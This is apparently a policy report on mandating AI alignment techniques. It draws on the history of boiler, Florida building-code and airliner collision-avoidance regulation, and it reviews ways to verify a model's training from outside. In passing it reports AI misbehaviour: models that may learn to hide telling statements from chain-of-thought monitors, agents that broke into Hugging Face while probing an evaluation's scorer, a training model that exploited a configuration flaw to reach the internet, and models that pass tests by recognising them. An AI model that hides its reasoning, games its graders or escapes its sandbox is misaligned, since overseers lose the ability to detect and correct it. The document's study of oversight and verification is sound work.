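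OpenAI and Anthropic have both admitted accidentally exposing reasoning to graders. Using a new detection system, OpenAI found that this had happened during part of the training of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. At Anthropic, a technical error exposed the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed the reasoning in a much smaller share of Opus 4.6's training, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

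The damage is uncertain. OpenAI found no clear decline in how well monitors could use its models' reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed and said the evidence removed about 80% of the additional concern. The remaining worry is about rare statements. Suppose a model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader penalized it only in those cases. The model could learn to leave out those remarks while its overall monitoring score stayed the same. Developers would then lose the evidence they most needed without detecting the loss in their tests.

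### Is the premise false today?

There is no good evidence that any of these candidates removes the cause of misalignment in frontier models. OpenAI, which helped to develop one of them and follows another, wrote in November 2026 that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company also relies on isolation and monitoring.

Some researchers are more optimistic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, even if alignment research makes no further progress, from 40–50% to 5–8%. They have good arguments. Models absorb a good deal about human values from their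 training text, and capabilities have grown gradually enough for developers to notice and correct mistakes.

In the same article, Jan Leike, who now leads a team at Anthropic, says the field is still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expect the serious difficulties once models are more capable than the people overseeing them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks aligned AI is possible but that companies will need regulation to achieve it, because they have to make their systems "millions of times safer". A thirtyfold reduction in test failures is far smaller than that, though the two figures measure different things.

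The optimists don't show that a known alignment technique exists either. Garriga-Alonso expects developers to succeed because they can learn from repeated failures. That is a reason for confidence in the development process as a whole, but a regulator couldn't use it to choose a particular method to write into law.

Incidents in 2026 count against claims that developers already have alignment under control. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated in August and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. This behaviour looks very much like the reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues measured. On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training exploited a configuration flaw to get limited access to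 the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company also held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

These events are weaker evidence about any particular technique. The September model had not finished training, a stage at which OpenAI says alignment is less certain. Neither incident allowed a comparison between a model that had received a given method and one that hadn't. The incidents do show that a leading developer's whole set of methods failed to prevent serious misbehaviour, so a law that treated alignment as solved would have been wrong in 2026.

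### Requiring a method that hides the problem

An early mandate could do harm as well as waste money. Suppose a legislature required every developer to penalise deceptive statements in a model's reasoning. The statements would probably become rarer and inspectors would record an improvement, but some models might merely have learned to leave the statements out. Højmark and colleagues warn more generally that training against misbehaviour may change only what a model believes its graders reward. Until the rule was changed, careful developers would then have to keep using a method that made their models harder to understand.

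The opposite rule, a ban on grading the reasoning, could also go wrong. Korbak and colleagues caution that firm commitments to preserve the chain of thought in its current form might block better methods, since supervising the reasoning directly could improve alignment. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a possible example, training models so that their reasoning gives more information about the coming answer than the question alone does. Monitors then predicted safety-related behaviour better on three benchmarks. A ban on every reward that depends on the reasoning might make this training illegal, even though the training serves the ban's purpose.

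### Cheap partial methods

This kind of uncertainty is a good reason to reject an expensive mandate but a much weaker reason to reject a cheap one. Neither American standard demands a complete solution. The Food and Drug Administration approves drugs that help patients without curing them, and vehicle standards have never had to prevent every death. A partial method could be worth requiring if it costs little and its failure wouldn't hide the problem.

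Checks against accidental grading fit this description well. Redwood Research guessed that a couple of person-weeks of work would have been enough for a process that caught most of the faulty training environments at Anthropic, though it called this wild speculation. If the work costs $20,000, society breaks even if the checks lower the chance of a $1 trillion loss by 1 in 50 million. The developer from the earlier example, with $50 billion to lose, breaks even at 1 in 2.5 million.

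At that price, a developer should want the checks even if the law doesn't require them. The problem at Anthropic seems to have been carelessness. Redwood Research suspected that many teams were building training environments and nobody was responsible for preventing this mistake. A legal duty would make somebody responsible. This reason for a mandate differs from the one for the $500 million technique.

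Besides the cost in wages, a ban would give up some safety if grading the reasoning turned out to improve alignment. A sensible rule would therefore require developers to keep the reasoning from graders by default, test for accidental exposure, and report it. A developer could still grade the reasoning on purpose if it published its evidence. This rule would allow the training in *Monitorability Is Trainable* and still cover every accident that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed.

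The case for requiring anti-scheming training is less clear. It does much better in tests than most methods, but it might partly teach models to recognise tests. Before making it compulsory, a regulator could reasonably ask for measurements of reward-seeking alongside it.

Partial methods can also encourage false confidence, especially once a regulator has approved them. A safety case could help. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A developer would have to explain what each method contributes and what happens if it fails. OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It admitted that such documents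 cannot yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

Outside researchers have begun to examine claims of this type. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to let a six-person team from Apollo Research work inside the company for four months. The team will assess whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developer's intentions, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal an attempt to do so. The findings could help show whether a technique changes a model's motives or only its test scores, but OpenAI may ask the team to remove confidential evidence from the published reports.

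## How boilers, buildings and aircraft got compulsory safety methods

US law already requires particular safety methods for steam boilers, houses in hurricane zones and airliners. Supporters of an alignment mandate can point to these requirements as precedents, and some of the rules have had good results. But rules that worked came decades after the first disasters, and one early boiler law required a device that failed.

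### Steamboats and the first boiler laws

In 1830 a boiler explosion on the steamboat *Helen McGregor*, near Memphis, killed about 60 people. The House of Representatives asked the Treasury to investigate, and the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, to find out why boilers explode. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes the experiments, which ran from 1831 to 1836 and included blowing up test boilers in a quarry. The Institute's team disproved a common belief that water in an overheated boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen and that the hydrogen then exploded. It also found that a boiler could burst without any sudden rise in pressure.

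Most people who ran boilers never saw these results, because the Institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report. In 1849 the government issued 10,000 copies of long extracts from it.

Congress passed its first boiler law in 1838, after an explosion on the steamboat *Moselle* killed 151 people. The act required owners to have their boilers inspected twice a year but didn't tell inspectors what to look for. An inspector's only income was the $5 the owner paid him for each visit. Many inspections were careless or fraudulent, and even an honest inspector could learn little about a boiler's strength just by looking at it.

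The second law, in 1852, fixed both problems. The government now paid the inspectors, and once a year they had to fill each boiler with water and pump it to one and a half times its working pressure. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler leaks or cracks in this test instead of exploding. The act also limited the working pressure, made engineers get a licence, and required a safety valve locked in a case to stop the crew tampering with it.

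Langlois and colleagues collected yearly figures for the western rivers, where most of the explosions happened. Grouping the years around the two laws gives these averages:

| Years | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–1831 | 48 | 344 |
| 1832–1838 | 21 | 228 |
| 1839–1845 | 10 | 78 |
| 1846–1852 | 8 | 98 |
| 1853–1860 | 2 | 28 |

The explosion rate halved after the 1838 law, but it had already more than halved before it. To separate the laws from this trend, Langlois and colleagues used a regression, which estimates the effects of several factors at once. In simplified form it was

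$$\ln(\text{explosion rate}) = a + b\,t + c\,R + \dots,$$

where $t$ is time, $R$ is 1 from 1853 onwards and 0 before, and the remaining terms allow for the age of the boats and how crowded they were. The estimate for $c$ was −1.049. Since $e^{-1.049}$ is about 0.35, explosions after the 1852 law were about 65% less frequent than the other factors predicted. The same calculation for deaths gives a drop of about 83%. A similar term for the 1838 law never had a significant effect.

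The benefit of the 1852 law shrank over time. Langlois and colleagues also projected the earlier trend forward, as if Congress had done nothing. The actual explosion rate was 77% below the projection in 1853 but only 42% below it in 1860, because boats would have become safer anyway. Around 1850, for example, many boats got a pump that kept water flowing into the boiler while the boat was stopped, which is when most explosions happened.

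Not all historians accept that the law worked. Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, cites an earlier dissertation by Denault, one of the three economists, for the view that nobody can show the inspection service reduced deaths. The regression is better evidence than a simple comparison of dates, and the 1852 law most likely helped, mainly through the water-pressure test. But Langlois and colleagues themselves suggest that government research may have improved safety more than government rules did. That supports critics of an alignment mandate who would rather governments funded research.

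### A required device that failed

The 1852 law also required the boiler maker or owner to fit fusible alloy, a mixture of metals that melts at a chosen temperature, so that steam would escape if the boiler overheated. The Treasury favoured one way of doing this, the Evans safety guard, which grew out of the Franklin Institute's research. It kept the alloy away from the steam pressure so that only heat would act on it. By 1855 the Treasury had put the guard on hundreds of steamboats.

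The engineers who ran the boilers hated the guard. In 1854 an association of 280 steamboat engineers in St. Louis argued that the alloy did not reliably melt at the right temperature. They also resented the guard because its supporters presented it as protection against careless engineers. Some crews tied their guards down. According to Bernhardt, one engineer swore that a senior inspector had told him to fill his guard with lead, though the inspector denied this.

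A Treasury official, William Gouge, defended the guard. Only four of the hundreds of boilers fitted with it had exploded, he wrote, and in two of those cases someone had tied the guard down. In February 1859 the *Princess*, which had a guard on every boiler, exploded and killed scores of people. The inspectors wanted to drop the requirement, but the Treasury Secretary told them that only Congress could drop it. Engineers and inspectors had quietly abandoned the guard by the early 1860s, but Congress did not change the law to allow plain tin plugs until 1871.

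The 1852 law's boiler test probably saved lives, but the technique the law required, an alloy guard, probably didn't. The test worked on a boiler of any design, and the inspector saw the result on the spot. Nobody could be sure that the guard's alloy would melt when it should until a boiler overheated. An alignment technique with good laboratory results could fail in the same way, especially if the researchers who have to apply it think it doesn't work and slows them down.

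### Insurers and the national boiler code

The steamboat laws did not cover boilers in factories. In 1865 an explosion on the *Sultana* killed about 1,500 people in the worst steamboat disaster in US history. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened a year later, as Design World recounts, and inspected the boilers it insured. The company had a direct reason to find faults, since it would have to pay for an explosion. *Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* claims that inspection lowered the share of premiums paid out for losses, and that spending less on inspection raised it. In 1915 inspectors found 26,808 cases of sediment or loose scale alone.

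Boilers kept exploding, though. Hartford's records for 1880, reprinted in Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, show 170 explosions that killed 259 people and injured 555. The boiler maker's handbook *Steam* reports 198 explosions in 1887, about the same as the ten-year average. The rate per boiler may still have fallen, because the number of boilers was growing. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* puts that number at about 100,000 in 1890, when the typical pressure was 80 pounds per square inch, up from 30 in 1850. With about 200 explosions a year, roughly one boiler in 500 exploded annually.

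On 10 March 1905 an old backup boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. The state set up a five-man board, which published rules for boilers in 1908, according to *140 Years and Counting* by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). In 1911 ASME's president, who also ran a boiler company, proposed a code that every state could use. A former member of the Massachusetts board chaired the code committee, and manufacturers, boiler users and government agencies took part. ASME published the first edition in 1915.

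An engineering society can't make law, so the code became compulsory only where a state adopted it. Today 49 of the 50 states have done so. In 1919 seven chief inspectors founded a National Board to apply the code the same way everywhere.

Boiler explosions are much rarer now than in the 1880s, but it is hard to say how much the code contributed. According to Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*, steel plates had replaced wrought iron before 1900, and the boiler makers' association had adopted standards that Hartford developed in 1888. These earlier improvements, together with the insurers' inspections, could explain much of the fall. The Massachusetts rules didn't end explosions at once. US Deadly Events' *Boiler explosion, Morewood Lake Ice Company* records one near Pittsfield in December 1910 that killed 17 people. Separating the causes would take a study like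 the one on steamboats, with yearly rates from before and after 1915.

The code may have helped most by making requirements uniform. A manufacturer could build boilers to one design for the whole country, and inspectors knew what to expect.

### Florida's building code

Fire insurers took a similar route with buildings. In 1896 they helped to found the National Fire Protection Association, which standardised sprinklers, and in 1905 they published a model building code that cities could adopt as law.

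After several severe storms, a panel of architects, engineers and builders worked out how strong a South Florida house had to be to withstand hurricanes, and Miami-Dade County adopted the resulting code at the end of 1957. A 1974 state law required every local government to adopt and enforce a minimum code, according to FLASH's *The Case for Preserving Florida's Building Code System* (2017). The rules and their enforcement still varied from place to place.

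Hurricane Andrew, which hit Florida in August 1992, destroyed 25,000 homes and put 11 insurance companies out of business. The International Code Council's *Florida Building Code Story* attributes $4 billion of the insured losses to poor enforcement in Miami-Dade, the first county to adopt the South Florida code. The governor appointed a study commission in 1996, and the state adopted a single building code in 2001.

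Seven hurricanes struck Florida between 2001 and 2010, four of them category three or above, giving economists an unusually good chance to measure the code's effect. Kevin Simmons of Austin College and his colleagues used insurance policies, claims and payments from across the state to compare homes built before and after the code. According to a summary of the study in The Journalist's Resource, the code reduced windstorm losses by up to 72%, and each extra dollar of building cost saved about $6 in losses. At that rate, the code paid for itself in about eight years.

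The 72% is the top of the range, although publicity for the code often leaves out the "up to". Newer homes also have newer roofs, which explains part of any simple gap in damage between old and new homes. Still, other evidence also suggests that the code reduces damage. University of Florida engineers examined 200 homes after the 2004 hurricanes and found less damage to those built after 2002, according to Claims Journal's *UF Study Shows Fla. Homes Built After 2002 Sustained Less Damage* (2005). Hurricane Ian brought gusts of 150 to 160 miles per hour in 2022, and a Florida Senate briefing says that none of 455 homes built under the modern code suffered structural damage. That figure comes from a research institute funded by insurers, which left out areas where the storm surge had destroyed buildings. It is therefore evidence about wind damage, which the code was mainly meant to reduce.

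Proper enforcement reduced losses by a further 15–25%, according to the International Code Council's *The Florida Building Code Story*. Czajkowski, Simmons and Done, in *Demonstrating the Intensive Benefit to the Local Implementation*, used ratings of how well each local government applied the code.

### Collision avoidance in airliners

The US government has certified aircraft designs since the 1920s. Under the Air Commerce Act of 1926, a manufacturer had to show officials that a design was airworthy, and each aircraft then had to match the approved design. Certification has had serious failures, including its approval of the Boeing 737 MAX, but it gave regulators an established way to add requirements.

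Equipment that warns pilots of a possible collision took much longer. Work on it sped up in 1956, after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon. NASA says engineers tried several designs over more than two decades, but the technology of the time wasn't good enough. By the 1980s they had one that worked, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS II. It sends radio signals to nearby aircraft and works out their positions from the replies. If another aircraft comes too close, it tells the pilot to climb or descend. Piedmont Airlines tested TCAS for about 2,000 flight hours, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

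On 31 August 1986 a small private plane hit an Aeromexico airliner over Cerritos, California, killing 82 people. Within weeks the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was preparing to require TCAS II, a collision-avoidance system. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that about 3,000 aircraft would need it, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, and that the agency had already spent more than $50 million on research.

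Congress turned the plan into law in December 1987, and the equipment reached the cockpit in stages:

1. The law gave the FAA 18 months to finish developing and certifying TCAS II. Airlines would then have 30 months to install it on every passenger aircraft with more than 30 seats.
2. The agency warned Congress that 18 months would be extremely difficult, partly because several manufacturers were building different versions.
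3. In January 1989 it issued the detailed rule, with a deadline of 31 December 1991, according to *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) Transition Program* (1990).
4. Congress amended the law in December 1989, and airlines got until the end of 1993.

The final deadline came seven years after the Cerritos collision, even though a tested design already existed. Cargo aircraft were still exempt, and a pilots' association later petitioned the agency to include them. The statute has since become more flexible, and one subsection of Title 49 of the U.S. Code allows any cockpit equipment that provides at least the same margin of safety as TCAS II. An alignment law that made its technique a default could work the same way.

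Collisions between airliners are too rare for a before-and-after count like Florida's, but one accident shows that TCAS could not prevent a collision when a crew did not follow its instructions. On 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane approached each other over Überlingen, in southern Germany. TCAS worked in both aircraft and issued instructions for the Russian crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend. At almost the same moment, a Swiss air traffic controller told the Russian crew to descend, and he repeated the order 14 seconds later. AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008) describes how the Russian crew obeyed the controller. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

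German investigators concluded that the collision would not have happened if both crews had followed TCAS. But the Russian crew had no clear rule. According to *DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (Albright, 2012), US regulations told pilots to follow TCAS over a controller, but international regulations had no rule on this. MiGFlug's *Überlingen* adds that the pilots' TCAS manual called the system a "back-up" to air traffic control, which crews could read as putting the controller first. Two Japanese airliners carrying 677 people had already nearly collided in January 2001 after a controller contradicted TCAS. The international rule giving TCAS priority came in November 2003.

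A mandate can therefore fail even when every cockpit has working equipment, if the people using it don't know when to trust it. The same problem could arise at an AI company. If a required monitor flags a training run and the engineer in charge thinks it is a false alarm, the law or the company must have already settled whether the engineer can overrule it.

### How frontier AI compares

Some of the conditions below were missing in some cases. For example, engineers developed TCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, without deliberately crashing airliners, and governments and airlines did more than insurers to bring it into use.

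| Condition | Boilers, houses and aircraft | Frontier AI | Position of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible, repeated failures | About 200 boiler explosions a year in the 1880s, seven Florida hurricanes in ten years | A few disclosed incidents, no catastrophe, and some failures that a model might conceal | Worse |
| Testing to destruction | Engineers blew up boilers in a quarry | Researchers can make small models misbehave on purpose, but stronger models may behave differently | Worse |
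| An object that inspectors can examine | A boiler holds pressure or leaks | A model may behave well only because it recognises the test | Worse |
| Insurers with money at stake | Hartford inspected the boilers that it insured | Insurers have no record of catastrophic losses from which to set a price | Worse |
| Slow change | Engineers could spend years on one design | Developers release new models within months | Worse |
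| Number of companies | Thousands of owners and builders | A handful of frontier developers | Better |
| Installing an improvement | Airlines had to refit each aircraft, and Florida's code covers only new homes | A developer can replace every copy of a model that it runs itself | Better |
| Records of what happened | Explosions often destroyed the evidence | Computers can log training and use in detail | Better |

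The most serious difference is the lack of visible failures. Florida could measure how well its building code worked because hurricanes kept hitting the state, and the steamboat study needed 36 years of accidents. An alignment technique meant to prevent a single catastrophe can't build up that kind of record. Smaller incidents help, and the 2026 break-ins by AI agents gave investigators a good deal to study, but they may not have the same causes as the catastrophe the law is meant to prevent.

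Testing to destruction is also riskier with AI. The Franklin Institute could test its boilers in a quarry and keep people away. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, so testing a dangerous ability can harm outsiders if the developer doesn't isolate the model properly. Tests can also miss faults in both boilers and AI models. Farm Collector, a magazine for owners of old machinery, warns that cracks along one type of boiler seam are invisible and don't show up in most water-pressure tests. A model, unlike a boiler, can also pass a test because it recognises the test and behaves better during it.

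Insurance would be harder to arrange for AI than for boilers because copies of a model share its faults. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 boilers and each has a 1 in 500 chance of exploding in a year. If the explosions are independent, the insurer expects 20 a year, and the number usually stays within about 9 of that. Now suppose it covers 10,000 companies using copies of one AI model, and each year there is a 1 in 500 chance that a shared fault makes them all fail together. The average is still 20 failures a year, but the insurer would see none in most years and 10,000 in a bad one, which it couldn't easily survive. Hurricane Andrew bankrupted 11 insurers in this way, by damaging thousands of insured homes at once.

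But copying also lets a developer spread a fix quickly once somebody finds one. Airlines took years to equip about 3,000 aircraft, and most of Florida's homes were built before the new code. A frontier developer could retrain one model and switch its users to the new version within days. It couldn't replace the copies other people hold, though, if it had published the model's weights or thieves had stolen them.

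The small number of developers is a more dependable advantage. The 1852 law provided nine supervising inspectors for all the steamboats in the country, and some inspectors had to cover hundreds of miles of river. A regulator with the same number of experts could assign at least one to each leading AI company. Detailed logs would also help those experts. After the *Princess* exploded, inspectors couldn't tell whether the crew had tied down the safety guards, because too little of the boilers was left. A developer that keeps its training records can give investigators far more evidence, although somebody has to check that the records are complete.

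The speed of AI development makes these advantages more important. The Franklin Institute finished its experiments 16 years before Congress passed a boiler law that worked, and the final TCAS deadline came 37 years after the Grand Canyon collision. Much of that time was spent waiting for technology, accidents or Congress. A legislature that already had good evidence for an alignment technique could move faster, since it would have few companies to deal with and no hardware to refit. But it couldn't shorten the years of use that engineers need to learn which methods fail. The safety guard, for example, was on hundreds of boats before its faults became clear.

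## Checking from outside how a model was trained

An AI model is a file of numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers which documents or rewards produced them. To enforce a standard that requires a particular training technique, a regulator therefore needs a record of the training and a way to check whether the record is true.

"The developer applied the technique correctly" bundles together five claims, and an outsider could confirm some of them while doubting the rest:

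1. The model in use came from the training run that the developer declared.
2. That run used the declared data, code and reward.
3. The run included the whole of the required step.
4. No later training undid the step.
5. The developer carried out no undeclared run.

The link between the model and the run is the easiest to check. The inspector compares the hash of the weights at the end of the declared run with the hash of the model in use. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file is altered. A match links the model to the run and also rules out later training of that copy, since training would alter the weights. If the hashes differ, the developer has to declare what it did after the run, and somebody has to test whether the technique's effect survived in the finished model.

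### Re-running parts of the training

Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps, and developers routinely save copies, called checkpoints, along the way. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) turned this habit into evidence, originally so that the owner of a stolen model could prove who had trained it. The check works as follows:

1. The developer keeps the checkpoints, the data it used between them, and settings such as the learning rate.
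2. The inspector picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints.
3. Starting from the earlier checkpoint of each pair, the inspector repeats the training on the recorded data.
4. The inspector compares the result with the later checkpoint.

If $W_{i+k}$ is the developer's later checkpoint and $W'_{i+k}$ is the inspector's version, the segment passes when

$$\lVert W_{i+k} - W'_{i+k} \rVert < \varepsilon.$$

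The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is necessary because tiny differences in how chips do arithmetic make even two honest runs drift apart.

Repeating a whole run would cost as much as the original, so the inspector has to sample. Suppose the $500 million sample technique divides into 100,000 equal segments, each costing $5,000 to repeat. If the developer skipped a share $s$ of them, a randomly chosen check misses the fraud with probability $1-s$, and the chance of catching the developer after $n$ checks is

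$$1-(1-s)^n.$$

| Share skipped | Developer's saving | Caught by 10 checks ($50,000) | Caught by 150 checks ($750,000) | Caught by 3,000 checks ($15 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $250 million | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | $50 million | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | $10 million | 18% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | $500,000 | 1% | 14% | 95% |

Sampling is therefore an inexpensive defence against a developer that skips work to save money, because the omissions that are hard to catch save very little. It works poorly against a small change that matters a lot, such as adding a few documents that counteract the technique. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) acknowledges that any practical check will almost certainly miss a record that is false about only a few data points.

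The calculation also assumes that repeating a skipped segment always exposes it, and that the developer can't predict which segments the inspector will choose. *ReplayAudit* (2026) addresses the second assumption by making the trainer seal the record before a random number selects the steps. Its test used a model with 7 billion parameters and LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights while leaving the original ones unchanged. The random draw selected ten steps. The verifier reproduced seven and stopped at the eighth, after repeating 34 steps in all. The training had taken about six minutes, so the test was much smaller than a frontier run.

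Researchers have shown that some early schemes of this type could be forged. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a stricter version for regulators, who face developers willing to spend more on a forgery than on the training. Developers would commit to their data and settings before training began, and inspectors would keep some of their tests secret. Shavit left a provably secure method as an open problem.

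Choi and colleagues added a test cheap enough to run on every segment. A model briefly does better on text it has just seen, so the checkpoint saved straight after a segment should predict that segment's text unusually well. Their measure of memorisation for an example $d$ is

$$M(d,W) = \text{average loss on unseen examples} - \text{loss on } d,$$

where loss is the model's prediction error with weights $W$. The inspector looks at how much $M$ rises over the segment. Suppose the inspector sets a threshold that 10% of unseen examples fall below, and finds that 4% of the examples the developer claims to have used fall below it too. Skipped examples should look like unseen ones, so the developer can have skipped at most 0.04/0.10, or 40%, of them. The true share may be much lower.

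The team tested this on GPT-2 and on models of up to 1 billion parameters. The checks added as little as 1.3% to the computation used in training, but the inspector had to see the data and weights. The checks also require extra storage, since a single checkpoint of a large model may take up terabytes.

*Verde* (2025) removes the tolerance by making different machines produce bit-for-bit identical results. Several parties run the same training, and if their results differ, a referee finds the first step where they diverged. The referee can identify the correct result as long as at least one party is honest. This suits a customer who hires several computing firms, but a frontier developer would have to pay somebody else to repeat its whole run.

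### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that a calculation gave a stated result without revealing private inputs such as the model's weights and training data. An inspector relies on the cryptography and doesn't have to trust the developer's computers or repeat any training. In principle, such a proof could establish that every training step followed the declared procedure on the declared data.

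The difficulty is how long the proofs take to compute. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition network. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take almost three years.

Fine-tuning is more manageable. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved LoRA fine-tuning steps on models of up to 13 billion parameters. For the slowest model, proving a step on one training example took 249 seconds, plus 554 seconds for the cryptographic commitments the proof relies on. Checking the proof took under four seconds. At this speed, proving one pass over 2,400 examples, about as many as the agent in Chen and colleagues' frontier test used, would take about 22 days on a single processor, even with LoRA alone and a model of only 13 billion parameters.

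Liang and colleagues prove a model's test score, which is less demanding than proving how it was trained. The developer commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses the test questions, and the developer proves how the model scored. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the main calculations took 131 seconds to prove. This method would suit a performance standard, but it doesn't show how the developer trained the model.

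### Secure chips and flexible guarantees

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the computer's owner can't read or alter through ordinary software. They can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program they loaded. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes this for current chips from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI processors. The protection also covers the links between chips. An outsider checks the attestation by verifying a chain of signatures that leads back to the manufacturer.

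Attestation adds little overhead to training. *PAL*M* (2026) reports overheads of 0.014% and 5.61% in two settings when training GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on an Nvidia H100. For older chips that don't support attestation, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) uses the sampling method again, with a small secure processor recomputing random samples of the ordinary chips' work.

An attestation identifies a program, so somebody still has to read the program to see whether it applies the technique. The more serious weakness is that the chips can be physically attacked. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that chip makers have favoured speed, even when it makes chips less resistant to such attacks. That choice is reasonable for protecting a cloud customer from a hacker, but much less suitable when the developer being checked has the chips in its own building. Shavit suggests that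 inspectors examine a sample of chips for damage, since most physical attacks leave marks that would be nearly impossible to hide.

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check training without secure chips. A neutral company runs the training on its platform, which records and signs the data, settings and results with negligible loss of speed. The inspector has to trust that company. The prototype accepts only small jobs of approved types and doesn't allow custom code, and frontier developers would probably reject that restriction.

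Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are a more ambitious proposal. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can monitor everything going in and out. The second processor could certify which training technique the developer had used. It could also enforce a rule, for example by stopping a large run that lacked a required safety feature. If someone opened the enclosure, the device would erase the secret key it uses to sign its certifications. The design would be open source so that all sides could inspect it, but they would still have to trust the factories and everyone who handled the devices in transit.

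This is still a design, so a legislature shouldn't write a law in 2026 that depends on it. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to be less secure and to support only simpler rules. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

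### Accounting for all large-scale computing

Even a perfect record of one training run is no evidence about another run that the developer did not declare. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates checking declared computing from searching for undeclared computing, which includes both secret work in known data centres and data centres that nobody has reported.

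For known data centres, Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which the operator lists every job and inspectors verify enough of the list to show that too little capacity is left for a violation. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips. In 30 days they provide 72 million chip-hours. If inspectors confirm jobs that used 70 million, 2 million remain. A chip that performs $10^{15}$ operations a second could do at most

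$$2{,}000{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 10^{15} = 7.2 \times 10^{24}$$

operations in that time. This is about 7% of the 10^26 operations at which several US laws apply, so the operator can't have hidden a whole frontier run there that month. It could easily have hidden some fine-tuning.

Shavit's proposal also covers this claim. Each chip would save a hash of the weights in its memory at random times, and inspectors would visit a random sample of chips and match the hashes to declared runs. If a forbidden run uses $N$ of a company's $C$ chips, the chance that one inspected chip holds evidence is

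$$q = \frac{N}{C}\left(1-e^{-fT}\right),$$

where $f$ is the number of hashes saved per day and $T$ is the number of days between inspections. A run of about $1.3 \times 10^{26}$ operations would occupy roughly 4,000 chips of the H100 type for a year. If the company owns 100,000 such chips, each saves a hash every ten days on average and inspectors come every 30 days, $q$ is about 3.8%. Putting $q$ in place of $s$ in the earlier formula, about 60 inspections a year give a 90% chance of finding the run. For a run the size of GPT-3, about 400 times smaller, Shavit's figure is 24,300 inspections.

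This is a serious gap in the fourth claim, because undoing an alignment technique may take far less computing than training the model did. Shavit says his system doesn't cover small-scale training. Matching hashes helps with any copy the inspector can reach, but a developer could keep an altered copy for its own staff.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) instead proposes placing devices on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world and hashing everything that passes through. An auditor could later demand the data behind any hash. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would give the auditor a 96% chance of finding at least one of them. The team expects a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small group of engineers. The devices are meant to stop results leaving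 a data centre unnoticed, and they wouldn't find a secret data centre. To find one, governments would have to track chips from the factory onwards, and Shavit notes that companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips by 2023.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as deployable now, though it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Baker and colleagues also discuss whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, which are simple and have precedents, but they are unsure how well these would work. A national regulator has an easier job than two rival states checking each other, because it can order a company to admit inspectors.

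| Method | Claims it can support | What the inspector has to trust | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching hashes | The model came from the run, with no later training | That the inspector saw the copy in use | Ordinary software |
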